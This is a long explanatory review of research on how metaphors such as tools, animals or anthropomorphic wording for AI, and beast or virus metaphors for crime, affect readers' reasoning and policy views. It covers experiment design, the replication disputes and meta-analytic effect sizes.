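# Metaphors for AI and Their Measured Effects on Reasoning and Policy

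## What is a metaphorical frame, and how is its effect measured?

People often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something more familiar, such as a tool, a parrot, an alien or a child. Many commentators believe that these comparisons steer how the public judges AI and how governments regulate it. Psychologists and communication researchers test beliefs of this kind by changing the wording of a text and measuring what happens to its readers. Take one piece of news about a bank, written three ways:

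- The bank's new AI is a power tool that sometimes slips in the operator's hand.
- The bank's new AI is an animal that sometimes slips its leash.
- The bank's new AI system sometimes takes actions that the bank did not intend.

All three versions describe the same event, but the tool version suggests a careless operator, the animal version suggests a weak restraint, and the plain version suggests no particular cause. If someone who read the animal version then wanted stricter rules than someone who read the tool version, that alone wouldn't show that the wording made the difference. The two readers may also differ in age, in politics, or in what they already thought of banks.

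### Source, target and mapping

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. In the animal sentence, the source is a leashed animal and the target is the bank's AI system. In *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, the linguist George Lakoff (1992) calls the set of correspondences between source and target a mapping. His standard example is LOVE IS A JOURNEY, in which the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their shared goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road.

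Once the correspondences are in place, people can use what they know about travel to draw inferences about love. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can try to get it moving, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out. So when one lover says "we're stuck", both understand that they can repair the relationship, remain in it without hope of reaching their goals, or leave, even though the sentence mentions none of these options.

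Comparing the bank's AI system to an animal works the same way. The system is the animal, the bank is its keeper, the safeguards are the leash, and an unintended action is an escape. Anyone who knows about dogs can conclude that the keeper should pay for the damage and buy a stronger leash. Comparing the system to a power tool suggests different remedies, such as a guard over the blade or training for the operator. A metaphorical frame, then, is a description that presents one thing as another and so suggests what causes a problem and what to do about it.

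Lakoff had earlier set out the larger theory, called conceptual metaphor theory, with the philosopher Mark Johnson in *Metaphors We Live By*. They claim that metaphor is part of thought and action as well as language, and that most of our ordinary conceptual system is metaphorical. For example, English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down arguments. Lakoff and Johnson hold that this vocabulary reflects a concept, ARGUMENT IS WAR, which partly structures what people do when they argue. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the partners aim for a balanced and pleasing performance. People there would behave differently, and we would probably not recognise what they were doing as arguing.

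The evidence for this theory is mostly linguistic, as Lakoff and Johnson say. It shows that many expressions form coherent families, which would be an odd coincidence if each were a separate figure of speech. It does not show that hearing one of these expressions changes a person's later judgments. The theory could be true even if an experiment found no such change, because if English speakers already think of argument as war, one more military verb may add nothing. A new metaphor might also sway readers for an hour without becoming part of their conceptual system. Framing experiments test the narrower claim that exposure to a metaphor changes judgment, and commentators' worries about metaphors for AI depend on that claim.

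### Metaphors, labels, anthropomorphic language and content

In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) distinguish frames in thought, such as a person's knowledge about children's birthday parties, from frames in communication, which are features of a message. Experimenters manipulate the message. The review defines a framing effect broadly, as any measurable impact of a change in linguistic structure or content on what people think, feel or do. This breadth is a problem because the definition covers several kinds of change, and a result about one kind provides little evidence about the others.

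A label can influence people without making them think of one domain in terms of another. Flusberg and colleagues describe studies in which people spent more of an unexpected payment when it was called a "bonus" than when it was called a "rebate". The word "rebate" implies that the money was already theirs. A company makes a similar choice of label when it sells its product as "AI" or as "statistical software". But a noun can be both a label and a metaphor, as when someone calls police officers guardians.

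Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or traits to a system, with words such as "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of a text about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One version states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Whether "think" is a metaphor here depends on the reader, since someone who believes that the models literally think will find nothing figurative in it. Many metaphors for AI, such as the leashed animal, involve a living thing but not a human. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier scheme that includes biological metaphors as one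 of four groups of anthropomorphic descriptions. The other three groups give a system a mind, give it agency, or treat it as a communicator.

DeVrio and colleagues studied the human-sounding text that AI systems produce, such as a chatbot's plea that the user not hate it. Experiments on that kind of text don't test the effects of how journalists describe chatbots.

Some words belong to several categories at once. "Hallucination", the usual term for false information a model presents as true, is a label, borrows from human perception, and may suggest that the model has experiences. Critics tend to object to such words because of their effects. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, for instance, asserts that anthropomorphizing language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. This is a claim about how language affects readers' thinking, and Hou and colleagues observe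 that such arguments often rest on an assumption few people have examined.

A content frame gives readers different facts or arguments, whatever the style. Hou and colleagues deliberately included one, the Doomsday packet, which is a set of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One passage includes a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. A reader who is more worried after reading the packet may have been persuaded by its reasons, so the result would not be evidence that metaphors work.

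Experiments on metaphor proper also differ in how much of the message they change. In a word-level frame, the researcher changes a few metaphorical words in an otherwise identical text. Flusberg and colleagues describe one such text, about a man with cancer who faces either a "battle" or a "journey". A concept-level frame builds the whole message around a comparison, with or without metaphorical words. For example, a news report that focuses on who leads in the polls treats politics as a race even if it never uses the word "race". Such a report usually gives different information from one about the candidates' policies. Concept-level frames therefore overlap with content frames, which makes a large effect from one of them harder to attribute to the metaphor.

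### A basic experiment

To test the bank sentences, a researcher writes two copies of a short news report that differ only in the tool or animal wording. A computer randomly assigns each participant one copy to read. All participants then answer the same question, such as how strongly they would support a licensing rule for AI in banking, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). The researcher compares the two groups' average answers.

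Random assignment separates the effect of a metaphor from the beliefs people already held. People who call AI a monster in ordinary life probably feared it beforehand, so if a survey finds that they favour strict laws, the result doesn't show whether the metaphor or the fear came first. If enough participants are randomly assigned to read one of two texts, the two groups will contain roughly equal shares of worriers, enthusiasts, pensioners and programmers, and any difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the text.

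Real studies add refinements. Hou and colleagues recruited Americans without a computing background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions about AI, read several pages of articles, took a comprehension test, and answered questions again; the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine test items right. The measure of interest was a difference between two changes:

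effect of wording = (after − before, anthropomorphic text) − (after − before, plain text)

Suppose that agreement with "humans may lose control of AI" rises from 3.0 to 3.4 among readers of the anthropomorphic text and from 3.1 to 3.4 among readers of the plain one. Reading about AI has raised concern in both groups, and the anthropomorphic wording accounts for only 0.1 points of the first group's 0.4-point rise. The Doomsday packet served as a check on the method. If even that packet had changed nobody's answers, finding no effect from anthropomorphic wording would have meant little, because the questions might have been too insensitive to detect any change.

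Matching the texts so that they differ only in style is difficult. In the anthropomorphic version of one passage, recommendation systems power and influence what people see online. In the plain version, companies use the systems to exert that influence. The edit replaces an apparent agent with a real one, which arguably gives readers new information about who is responsible. It may be impossible to remove the agency from a sentence about software without naming the people behind it, but then the two versions differ in more than style.

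### Why two metaphors need a neutral control

Imagine that 60% of those who read the animal version support the licensing rule, against 50% of those who read the tool version. It is tempting to conclude that the animal frightened people. The data are just as compatible with a reassuring tool. Only a neutral control, a group that reads the same information without the metaphor, can separate the possibilities:

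| Support in the neutral group | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50% | The animal raised support by 10 points; the tool had no effect |
| 55% | The animal raised support by 5 points; the tool lowered it by 5 |
| 60% | The tool lowered support by 10 points; the animal had no effect |
| 65% | Both lowered support, the tool by 15 points and the animal by 5 |

The best-known experiments in the field, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), described crime in a fictitious city as either a beast or a virus. A central complaint was that they had no non-metaphorical version for comparison. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one that opened with "Crime is a problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked for policy preferences before the reading, because a text about rising crime might shift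 every group's preferences in the same direction, whatever its first line. They left this question out of the other two because asking it in advance can influence later answers.

Steen and colleagues also noticed that the original report went on to describe a city whose "defense systems have weakened" and which had "succumbed" to crime. These phrases suit a beast and a virus equally well, so even readers of the "problem" version encountered plenty of metaphor. The researchers therefore wrote a parallel set of texts with plainer wording throughout.

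A comparison of two metaphors without a control can show that the choice between them matters, which may be all that an editor with two draft headlines wants to know. But it cannot show that calling AI an animal makes people afraid.

### Reading the results

Studies measure opinion on different scales, so researchers convert the gap between groups into a common unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation, pooled across the groups):

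$$d = \frac{\text{average}_1 - \text{average}_2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the animal group averages 4.6 on the seven-point licensing question, the neutral group averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, but warns that they are arbitrary. An intervention that reliably cut suicide rates would be valuable even at d = 0.1. He also recommends reporting the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, which is more intuitive. With no effect, that chance is 50%. At d = 0.2, it is about 56% if the answers follow a bell curve, and most of the variation in opinion would be unrelated to the metaphor.

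The size of an effect differs from its statistical significance, which concerns how surprising the data would be if the wording had no effect. An observed d of 0.2 would miss the usual 5% threshold with 100 readers in each group but pass it easily with 1,000. Larger samples give a study more statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

A non-significant result can mean either that the wording had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, can help distinguish these cases. As *Replication of null results* explains, a value well above 1 in favour of "no effect" is evidence of absence, while a value near 1 is inconclusive. Among readers of the Doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues found a factor of about 37 in favour of a change in confidence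 in AI safety testing, and one of about 5 in favour of no change in how much responsibility people assign to a system's user.

Preregistration guards against a different problem, researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the answers. They publicly post their design and analysis plan before they know the outcome, then report every analysis they planned, as *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* stipulates. Someone who tests a metaphor with no effect on thirteen independent questions has a 49% chance of at least one "significant" result, and without a preregistered plan could report only that result.

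## Do metaphors change how people reason about a social problem?

English speakers talk about crime as a disease when they say that an epidemic of crime plagues a city, and as a beast when they say that criminals prey on their victims or that police hunt criminals down. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky wanted to know whether such metaphors affect how people reason about crime. If they do, people who read that crime is a virus should want to deal with it as they would a virus, and people who read that crime is a beast should want to catch it and lock it up.

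To work out what each metaphor implies, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should handle a literal virus or wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus proposed finding its source and preventing its spread, for instance with a vaccine or lessons in hygiene, while everyone who imagined the beast proposed capturing it and then caging or killing it. The researchers matched the virus answers to reform, which means looking for the root causes of crime and improving schools, health care or the economy, and the beast answers to enforcement, which means more police, harsher penalties and more jails.

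### Five experiments on a fictitious city

In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about a city called Addison. One version opened with "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later described crime as "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other version described crime as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was identical and consisted mostly of statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

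Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. They counted an evenly mixed answer as half of each and dropped 30 answers that proposed nothing. Both groups favoured enforcement, but the share was higher among students who read the beast version (74%) than among those who read the virus version (56%).

That report contained several metaphorical phrases. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's next experiment, the two versions differed by only one word. People read either "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison". The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 253 Americans. The gap barely changed, with 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus" favouring enforcement.

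However, 81 people had asked only for a larger police force, which was ambiguous because a police officer can arrest burglars or run a youth club. The researchers had therefore also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was, and they used the replies to reclassify these answers. The share of answers classed as enforcement then fell to 59% among people who read the beast metaphor and 37% among those who read the virus metaphor, which widened the gap from 17 to 22 percentage points.

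The 2011 series had no neutral control, but one of its experiments came close. Its 236 participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that began "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". Which word they were given made no difference. After the same reclassification, about half of each group favoured enforcement, between the 59% and the 37%. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that both metaphors had moved opinion. The comparison is weak evidence because people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, and one set of readers had just done a vocabulary exercise.

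People who write down their own proposal may report whatever comes to mind first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore gave a list of options to 178 new readers of the versions with a one-word metaphor. They asked which of four areas each reader would investigate before advising the city: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or the prisons. Seeing the alternatives made people more interested in reform overall, but 40% of those who read that crime was a beast still chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read that it was a virus.

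The researchers then moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last, and the effect disappeared: 31% of people who read the beast version and 36% of those who read the virus version chose the police or the prisons. They inferred that a metaphor has to come early enough to affect how people read what follows. Each group had fewer than 90 usable answers, so chance could also have played a part, although the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

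Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphor's effect was larger than the difference between political parties. Across the four online experiments, 48% of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement, and 40% of those from Democrats and Independents did. That 8-point difference is less than half the gaps between readers of the beast and virus metaphors. Republicans also seemed less influenced by the metaphors. In the two online experiments that found an effect, 63% of the answers from Democrats and Independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of those from Republicans, which is about what chance would produce. But only 85 Republicans took part in those two experiments.

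### Choosing from a list of policies

Voters usually choose between crime policies that other people have proposed, and a metaphor might influence that choice less than it influences the policies people come up with themselves. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore gave readers policies to compare.

The researchers first checked whether people see the connection between the metaphors and the policies when it is pointed out. They told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then asked which programme each official probably supported. For the beast official, 87% picked an enforcement programme. For the virus official, 60% picked a reform programme. The virus metaphor is therefore much less strongly associated with reform than the beast metaphor is with enforcement, perhaps because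 people also speak of fighting a virus.

In three further experiments, a total of 939 people read one of the one-word versions and then ranked a list of policies by preference. The policies were more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education with after-school programmes, and expanded welfare with new jobs. In two of the experiments, the list also included a fifth policy, neighbourhood watch programmes with more community outreach.

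Of the participants who read the beast metaphor, 42% chose enforcement first, compared with 31% of those who read the virus metaphor, and the gap was 10 to 13 points in each experiment. The combined effect size is a Cohen's w of about 0.12, down from about 0.18 in the original experiment with students. Researchers often use w instead of Cohen's d for differences between percentages. By convention, a w of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, and with two equal groups d is roughly twice w.

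To decide which policies counted as enforcement, the researchers had asked 35 other people to rate each one from 0 (purely reform) to 100 (purely enforcement). Patrols and prison sentences averaged above 85, while education and welfare averaged about 20. Neighbourhood watch averaged 59, but its ratings varied widely. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as enforcement but called it a more balanced approach. Their result held when they excluded the people who had chosen it.

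This time, the difference between the parties was about twice the effect of the metaphor. Enforcement was the first choice of 55% of Republicans, 33% of Independents and 32% of Democrats. Democrats and Independents again moved in the expected direction, by 12 and 13 points, but Republicans moved 3 points the other way. The study had too few Republicans (155) to establish this contrast on its own, but the contrast became statistically significant when the researchers added the data from 2011. Their preferred explanation is that many Republicans had firm views on crime, not that Republicans resist framing in general. They cite an earlier study in which Republicans were much more willing to support a carbon charge labelled an "offset" than one labelled a "tax".

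### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen and colleagues doubted that a single word could have had this effect without support from the report's other metaphors. They therefore paired each of the three openings (beast, virus and the neutral "problem") with both the original text and their plainer version. If the supporting metaphors mattered, beast and virus readers should have differed most when given the original text, with readers of the neutral opening falling between them.

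Their first experiment used 253 Dutch participants and a real city, Almere, because Dutch readers would have been suspicious of an unfamiliar city with so much crime. They repeated it in English with 259 Americans and the fictitious city of Addison, to rule out the language or the city as an explanation for the results. They then tested 252 Americans without asking for their opinions before they read the text. Each of these experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the metaphor but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so they ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 people.

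None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Participants ranked the five policies from the 2013 list, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement policies, including neighbourhood watch. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.10 for the neutral opening, 1.09 for the virus and 1.05 for the beast. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference either. The researchers also analysed first choices alone, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done, and again found no effect. Virus readers ranked an enforcement policy first more often than beast readers in three of the four experiments, but chance could explain each difference.

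People did favor enforcement more after reading, whichever text they had read. The average number of enforcement policies in their top two rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people want tougher measures.

Their design can't establish this. They asked about crime in the country's top ten cities before the reading and about crime in Almere or Addison afterwards, so people may have been responding to a different question. No group answered twice without reading about crime. Three of the five policies also counted as enforcement, so someone choosing at random would score 1.2 on average. Participants in the largest experiment scored 1.08, which shows no preference for enforcement. These problems affect the claim about reading, but not the finding about metaphors, which comes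 from comparing randomly assigned groups that answered the same question.

### Is neighbourhood watch enforcement or reform?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that Steen and colleagues had missed the effect by scoring one policy wrongly. In 2014, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 242 people to rate the five policies again. Four of the ratings had hardly moved since 2011, but neighbourhood watch had dropped from 59 to 37, on the reform side of the scale. When the same people matched policies to metaphors, they paired neighbourhood watch with the virus more often than with the beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky attribute the shift to changes in public debate, including prominent news stories about race and policing in 2013 and 2014.

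They then combined two sets of data from 2014, one from the 350 people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the original text with either metaphor, and one from 526 new participants. Under the old scoring, 61% of virus readers and 54% of beast readers chose enforcement first, the reverse of the prediction. Under the new scoring, the figures were 30% and 34%, as predicted. The direction of the result therefore depends on how researchers classify one policy.

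The new classification has good reasons behind it. It draws on seven times as many raters as the old one, and its raters gave their ratings at about the time of the experiments. The policy's wording also supports it, since it includes "community outreach", which few people would call enforcement. But the 2014 raters had just finished matching policies to beasts and viruses, which could have influenced their ratings.

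But classifying the policy correctly does not show that virus readers preferred reform. These were the first choices of the 876 people in the combined data:

| Policy | Beast readers | Virus readers |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare and jobs | 24% | 18% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 22% | 21% |
| Street patrols | 28% | 24% |
| Longer prison sentences | 6% | 6% |
| Neighbourhood watch and outreach | 20% | 32% |

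The large difference is in the last row, and it is too big to dismiss as chance. But a smaller share of virus readers (39%) than beast readers (46%) chose jobs or schools, whereas a general preference for reform should have raised that share. In 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky confirmed their result by leaving out everyone who chose neighbourhood watch. In the 2014 data, the same exclusion removes the effect, leaving 43% of each group favouring enforcement.

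The overall gap under the new scoring, 34% against 30%, is also unimpressive, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a significant effect from a statistical model that also took account of sex, age, politics and other factors. An automatic procedure chose the model's terms, including one that allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently. The significant coefficient in that model describes the effect on women, and the estimated effect on men is almost exactly zero. The theory does not predict this difference between the sexes, which was not itself significant.

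The recoding is therefore a reasonable correction to the scoring, but it does not make the data support the original claim. The data do support a narrower claim, that the virus metaphor made neighbourhood watch and outreach more attractive. That could be a real effect, since involving a whole community in prevention resembles public health work. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky had not predicted it, and they say they discovered it because Steen and colleagues had published their data.

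A better test leaves out the disputed policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 521 people to choose between street patrols and education reform. As predicted, more people chose patrols after reading the beast metaphor (61.0%) than after reading the virus metaphor (53.4%). The published test gave a p-value of 0.039, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. However, that test checks whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor, and the number of matches also depends on how many people read each version, because most people in both groups chose patrols. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive but not enough to settle the dispute.

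The reply also challenged the use of "problem" as a neutral control. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 248 people to rate how severe each opening made crime seem. "Problem" scored 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors in severity, but raters found it far more conventional than they found the metaphors. The researchers conclude that no literal sentence matches a metaphorical one in every other respect.

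They are probably right, and if people had reacted differently to "beast" and "problem", the difference would have been hard to explain. But Steen and colleagues found no difference to explain. And for a journalist deciding whether to use a metaphor, the ordinary phrase is the relevant comparison, even if it is duller and milder.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also suggested that even the experiment with 1,026 people might have been too small, because it divided them among six texts. But they calculated that detecting an effect of the size they had found with five policies requires 150 to 200 people for each metaphor. The two groups that read the original text with a metaphor were within that range, with 178 and 172 people.

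### A German replication and longer metaphors

Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment, which used several metaphorical phrases and asked for written answers, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They translated the report into German and gave it to students and graduates, 115 of whom gave usable answers. Half read a metaphor ("crime is a beast") and half read a simile ("crime is like a beast"), but the choice between metaphor and simile made no overall difference. The study did not include a neutral version.

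About a quarter of the answers gave equal weight to reform and enforcement. Among the rest, 43% of people who read the beast metaphor and 24% of those who read the virus metaphor favoured enforcement. Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, but it depends on two choices that favour a positive result. They left out the mixed answers, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky had split between the categories, and they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves their p-value. They acknowledge that the difference was not significant with the original scoring.

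The nonsignificant result is no evidence against an effect of the metaphor either. Christmann and Göhring planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, much larger than the one in the original experiment. With 115 people, they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The 5% threshold limits false positives to the same rate in samples of any size, although they worried that a very large sample might make chance differences significant.

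Translation was also a problem in their study, because Germans rarely apply the word "beast" to social problems. In a small follow-up, 30 students found the virus metaphor more familiar and fitting than the beast metaphor. Christmann and Göhring concluded that perhaps only the virus had worked as a frame, and that they would need a neutral condition to find out.

FORRT, a group that promotes open research methods, keeps a public replication record for Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 paper. The German study is the only entry, and FORRT lists it as successful on the basis of its abstract. The record omits that the result depended on the scoring, and that Steen and colleagues found no effect in four experiments with a later version of the design. It includes no direct replication after 2016, and no preregistered replication of the crime experiments seems to have been published.

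Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2015), in *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, reported limited support for the idea that a metaphor works better when a writer keeps it up for several sentences. They ran two experiments, one for each metaphor, with 354 and 361 participants. A computer assigned each person one of five texts, which contained progressively more sentences with metaphorical expressions, and the participants then rated how effective various policies would be. In one experiment, after an adjustment for political affiliation, ratings of the policies that fitted the metaphor showed a trend in the expected direction. In the other, the only trend was in ratings of policies that did not fit the metaphor. The researchers suggest that framing effects may be subtler than people have assumed.

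Thibodeau (2016), in *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion*, had more success by extending the metaphor to the descriptions of the policies. People who had read about a crime virus were even more likely to endorse social reforms described as "treatments", and those who had read about a crime beast were even more likely to endorse "attacking" the problem with harsh enforcement. Matching words were not enough, since people showed no preference for "treating" the virus with a larger police force. This suggests that a metaphor is more persuasive when a politician uses it for both the problem and the remedy, but it doesn't show that one word at the top of a news report has the same influence.

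### How the results compare

The gap between beast and virus readers was 17 or 18 points in the first two experiments, about 11 points when people ranked policies in 2013, and 5 to 8 points in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own experiments of 2014. Early studies often overestimate small effects, because results that are large by chance are more likely to attract attention. Changes in opinion about crime may also have narrowed the gap, as may the growing number of Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the experiment before, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky excluded those who said they had. Together, the results are compatible with either a shift of a few points in people's preferred crime policy or no general shift towards enforcement or reform.

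In the table, a positive w means beast readers favoured enforcement more than virus readers did. Where people ranked policies, the figures use their first choices. The results for Steen and colleagues combine the texts with and without supporting metaphors and keep the original scoring of neighbourhood watch.

| Study | Sample | Neutral control | Enforcement: beast v virus | Effect size (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
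| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 US students | No | 74% v 56% | 0.18 |
| Same paper, one word | 253 US adults | No | 71% v 54% | 0.17 |
| Same paper, area to investigate | 178 US adults | No | 40% v 22% | 0.19 |
| Same paper, metaphor in last sentence | 190 recruited online | No | 31% v 36% | −0.05 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2013, three experiments combined | 939 US adults | No | 42% v 31% | 0.12 |
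| Steen and colleagues 2014, Dutch version | 253 Dutch adults | Yes | 79% v 84% | −0.06 |
| Same paper, opinions also measured beforehand | 259 US adults | Yes | 51% v 60% | −0.09 |
| Same paper, no prior measure | 252 US adults | Yes | 60% v 58% | 0.02 |
| Same paper, large sample | 1,026 US adults | Yes | 53% v 55% | −0.02 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, five policies, new scoring | 526 US adults | No | 5 points higher for beast | 0.05 |
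| Same paper, two policies | 521 US adults | No | 61% v 53% | 0.08 |
| Reijnierse and colleagues 2015 | 354 and 361 | Five texts with increasing metaphor | Rated policies separately; weak, inconsistent trends | Not comparable |
| Christmann and Göhring 2016, mixed answers excluded | 85 of 115 German speakers | No | 43% v 24% | 0.20 |
| Same data, original scoring | 115 German speakers | No | 45% v 32% | 0.13 |

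## How large are metaphor effects across many studies?

The crime experiments tested one topic with a handful of texts, and their results ranged from an 18-point gap to none. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into a single estimate. Researchers search for every study that meets fixed criteria, convert each result to a common unit such as Cohen's d, and average them, giving more weight to more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. Suppose an experiment with 100 people yields d = 0.40 and another with 900 yields d = 0.05. The simple average is about 0.23, but weighting by number of participants gives 0.085.

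That calculation assumes that both experiments measure the same effect. Metaphors for crime, elections and the euro probably have different effects, so researchers often use a random-effects model. This model allows the true effect to vary from study to study and estimates the average. It also gives small studies somewhat more weight than they have in the example.

### Ninety-one experiments on political metaphors

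Three meta-analyses have compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) summarises the effects they found as small, heterogeneous and in favour of metaphor. The largest of the three, by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), covers 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017 on political issues, with 34,783 participants. About two thirds of the experiments took place in the United States.

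Brugman and colleagues counted a result as positive when opinion moved in the direction the metaphor suggested. One experiment likened geoengineering to natural processes, which should make people like it more. Another described elections in terms of military strategy, which should make people think worse of the news. Many experiments asked several questions, so the researchers averaged the answers within each experiment to avoid counting anyone twice.

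They included only experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version. This ruled out Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 crime experiments but not the four experiments in which Steen and colleagues found no effect. The omission matters little. If experiments are weighted by number of participants, adding all five from 2011 would raise the average effect for word-level frames from 0.04 to about 0.05.

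| | Experiments | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Agreement, if 50% agree without the metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All metaphorical frames | 91 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 54% |
| Word-level frames | 55 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 52% |
| Concept-level frames | 36 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 59% |
| Effect on beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 61% |
| Effect on attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 54% |
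| Effect on intentions | 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.27 | 54%, but compatible with no change |

The confidence interval is the range of plausible values for the average effect. The last column translates d into percentages by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point on it supports the policy. A metaphor moves the whole curve by d standard deviations, which carries some people past that point. If a share p of the control group supports the policy, then

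$$\text{support with the metaphor} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At d = 0.11, a metaphor wins over about four readers in every hundred when opinion is evenly split. It wins over fewer when opinion is lopsided, raising support from 10% to only 12%. Brugman and colleagues point out that a few extra votes can decide who leads a country, so even small effects may matter. But the word-level average is worth less than two points.

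### Beliefs, policies and the size of the change

In this meta-analysis, beliefs include how threatening a problem seems and who is to blame for it, while attitudes include which policy people prefer. Word-level frames had an average effect of d = 0.27 on beliefs and 0.03 on attitudes. Changing a few words may therefore affect how people see a problem but not what they want done about it. However, the belief estimate comes from 16 experiments, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48. Concept-level frames showed a smaller difference (0.33 for beliefs and 0.20 for attitudes), which could be due to chance.

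People can also change their beliefs without understanding the subject better. *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts* (2025) tested metaphors for the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints and greenwashing in an experiment with 510 people. Some of the metaphors slightly increased how well readers thought they understood the text, but none improved actual comprehension.

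There is too little evidence to tell whether metaphors affect intentions, such as whether people plan to vote. None of the 91 experiments measured political behaviour.

Concept-level frames had more than five times the effect of word-level frames. Brugman and colleagues suggest that this is because the comparison shapes the whole message. That may explain part of the difference, but the way they identified concept-level frames may also contribute. They looked up the name of each frame in a dictionary and counted the frame as metaphorical if the name had a more concrete basic meaning. By this test, the "game frame" and the "strategy frame" for election news were metaphorical even if the articles used no words from sport or war, while the "issue frame", which covers the substance of politics, was not.

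Articles about strategy and articles about issues also report different facts, so the 0.22 figure mixes the effects of metaphor and content in unknown proportions. The word-level figure of 0.04 is the better estimate of the effect of metaphorical wording alone.

The researchers also checked whether the effects depended on the type of participants, the setting, the country or the topic. They ran sixteen checks, eight for each kind of frame, and one gave a significant result. Concept-level frames had about half as much effect on topics in science and education (0.11) as on other topics (0.23). AI would presumably count as a science and education topic, but sixteen checks at the 5% threshold will produce about one false positive on average, so this is weak evidence that framing has less effect when the topic is AI.

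### Missing studies

Journals prefer striking results, and researchers may not write up experiments that found no effect. A meta-analysis of the published studies will then overestimate the effect. Brugman and colleagues tried to limit this publication bias by including doctoral dissertations and conference papers. They also ran several tests for it, which gave conflicting results.

Two of the tests checked whether effect size was related to sample size, and both found that smaller studies tended to show larger effects. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals filter out non-significant results, the small studies that remain will show inflated effects. The pattern can also have other causes, such as small studies happening to use stronger texts. The mix of word-level and concept-level frames does not obviously explain it, because the word-level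 experiments had both smaller samples on average (366 people against 407) and smaller effects.

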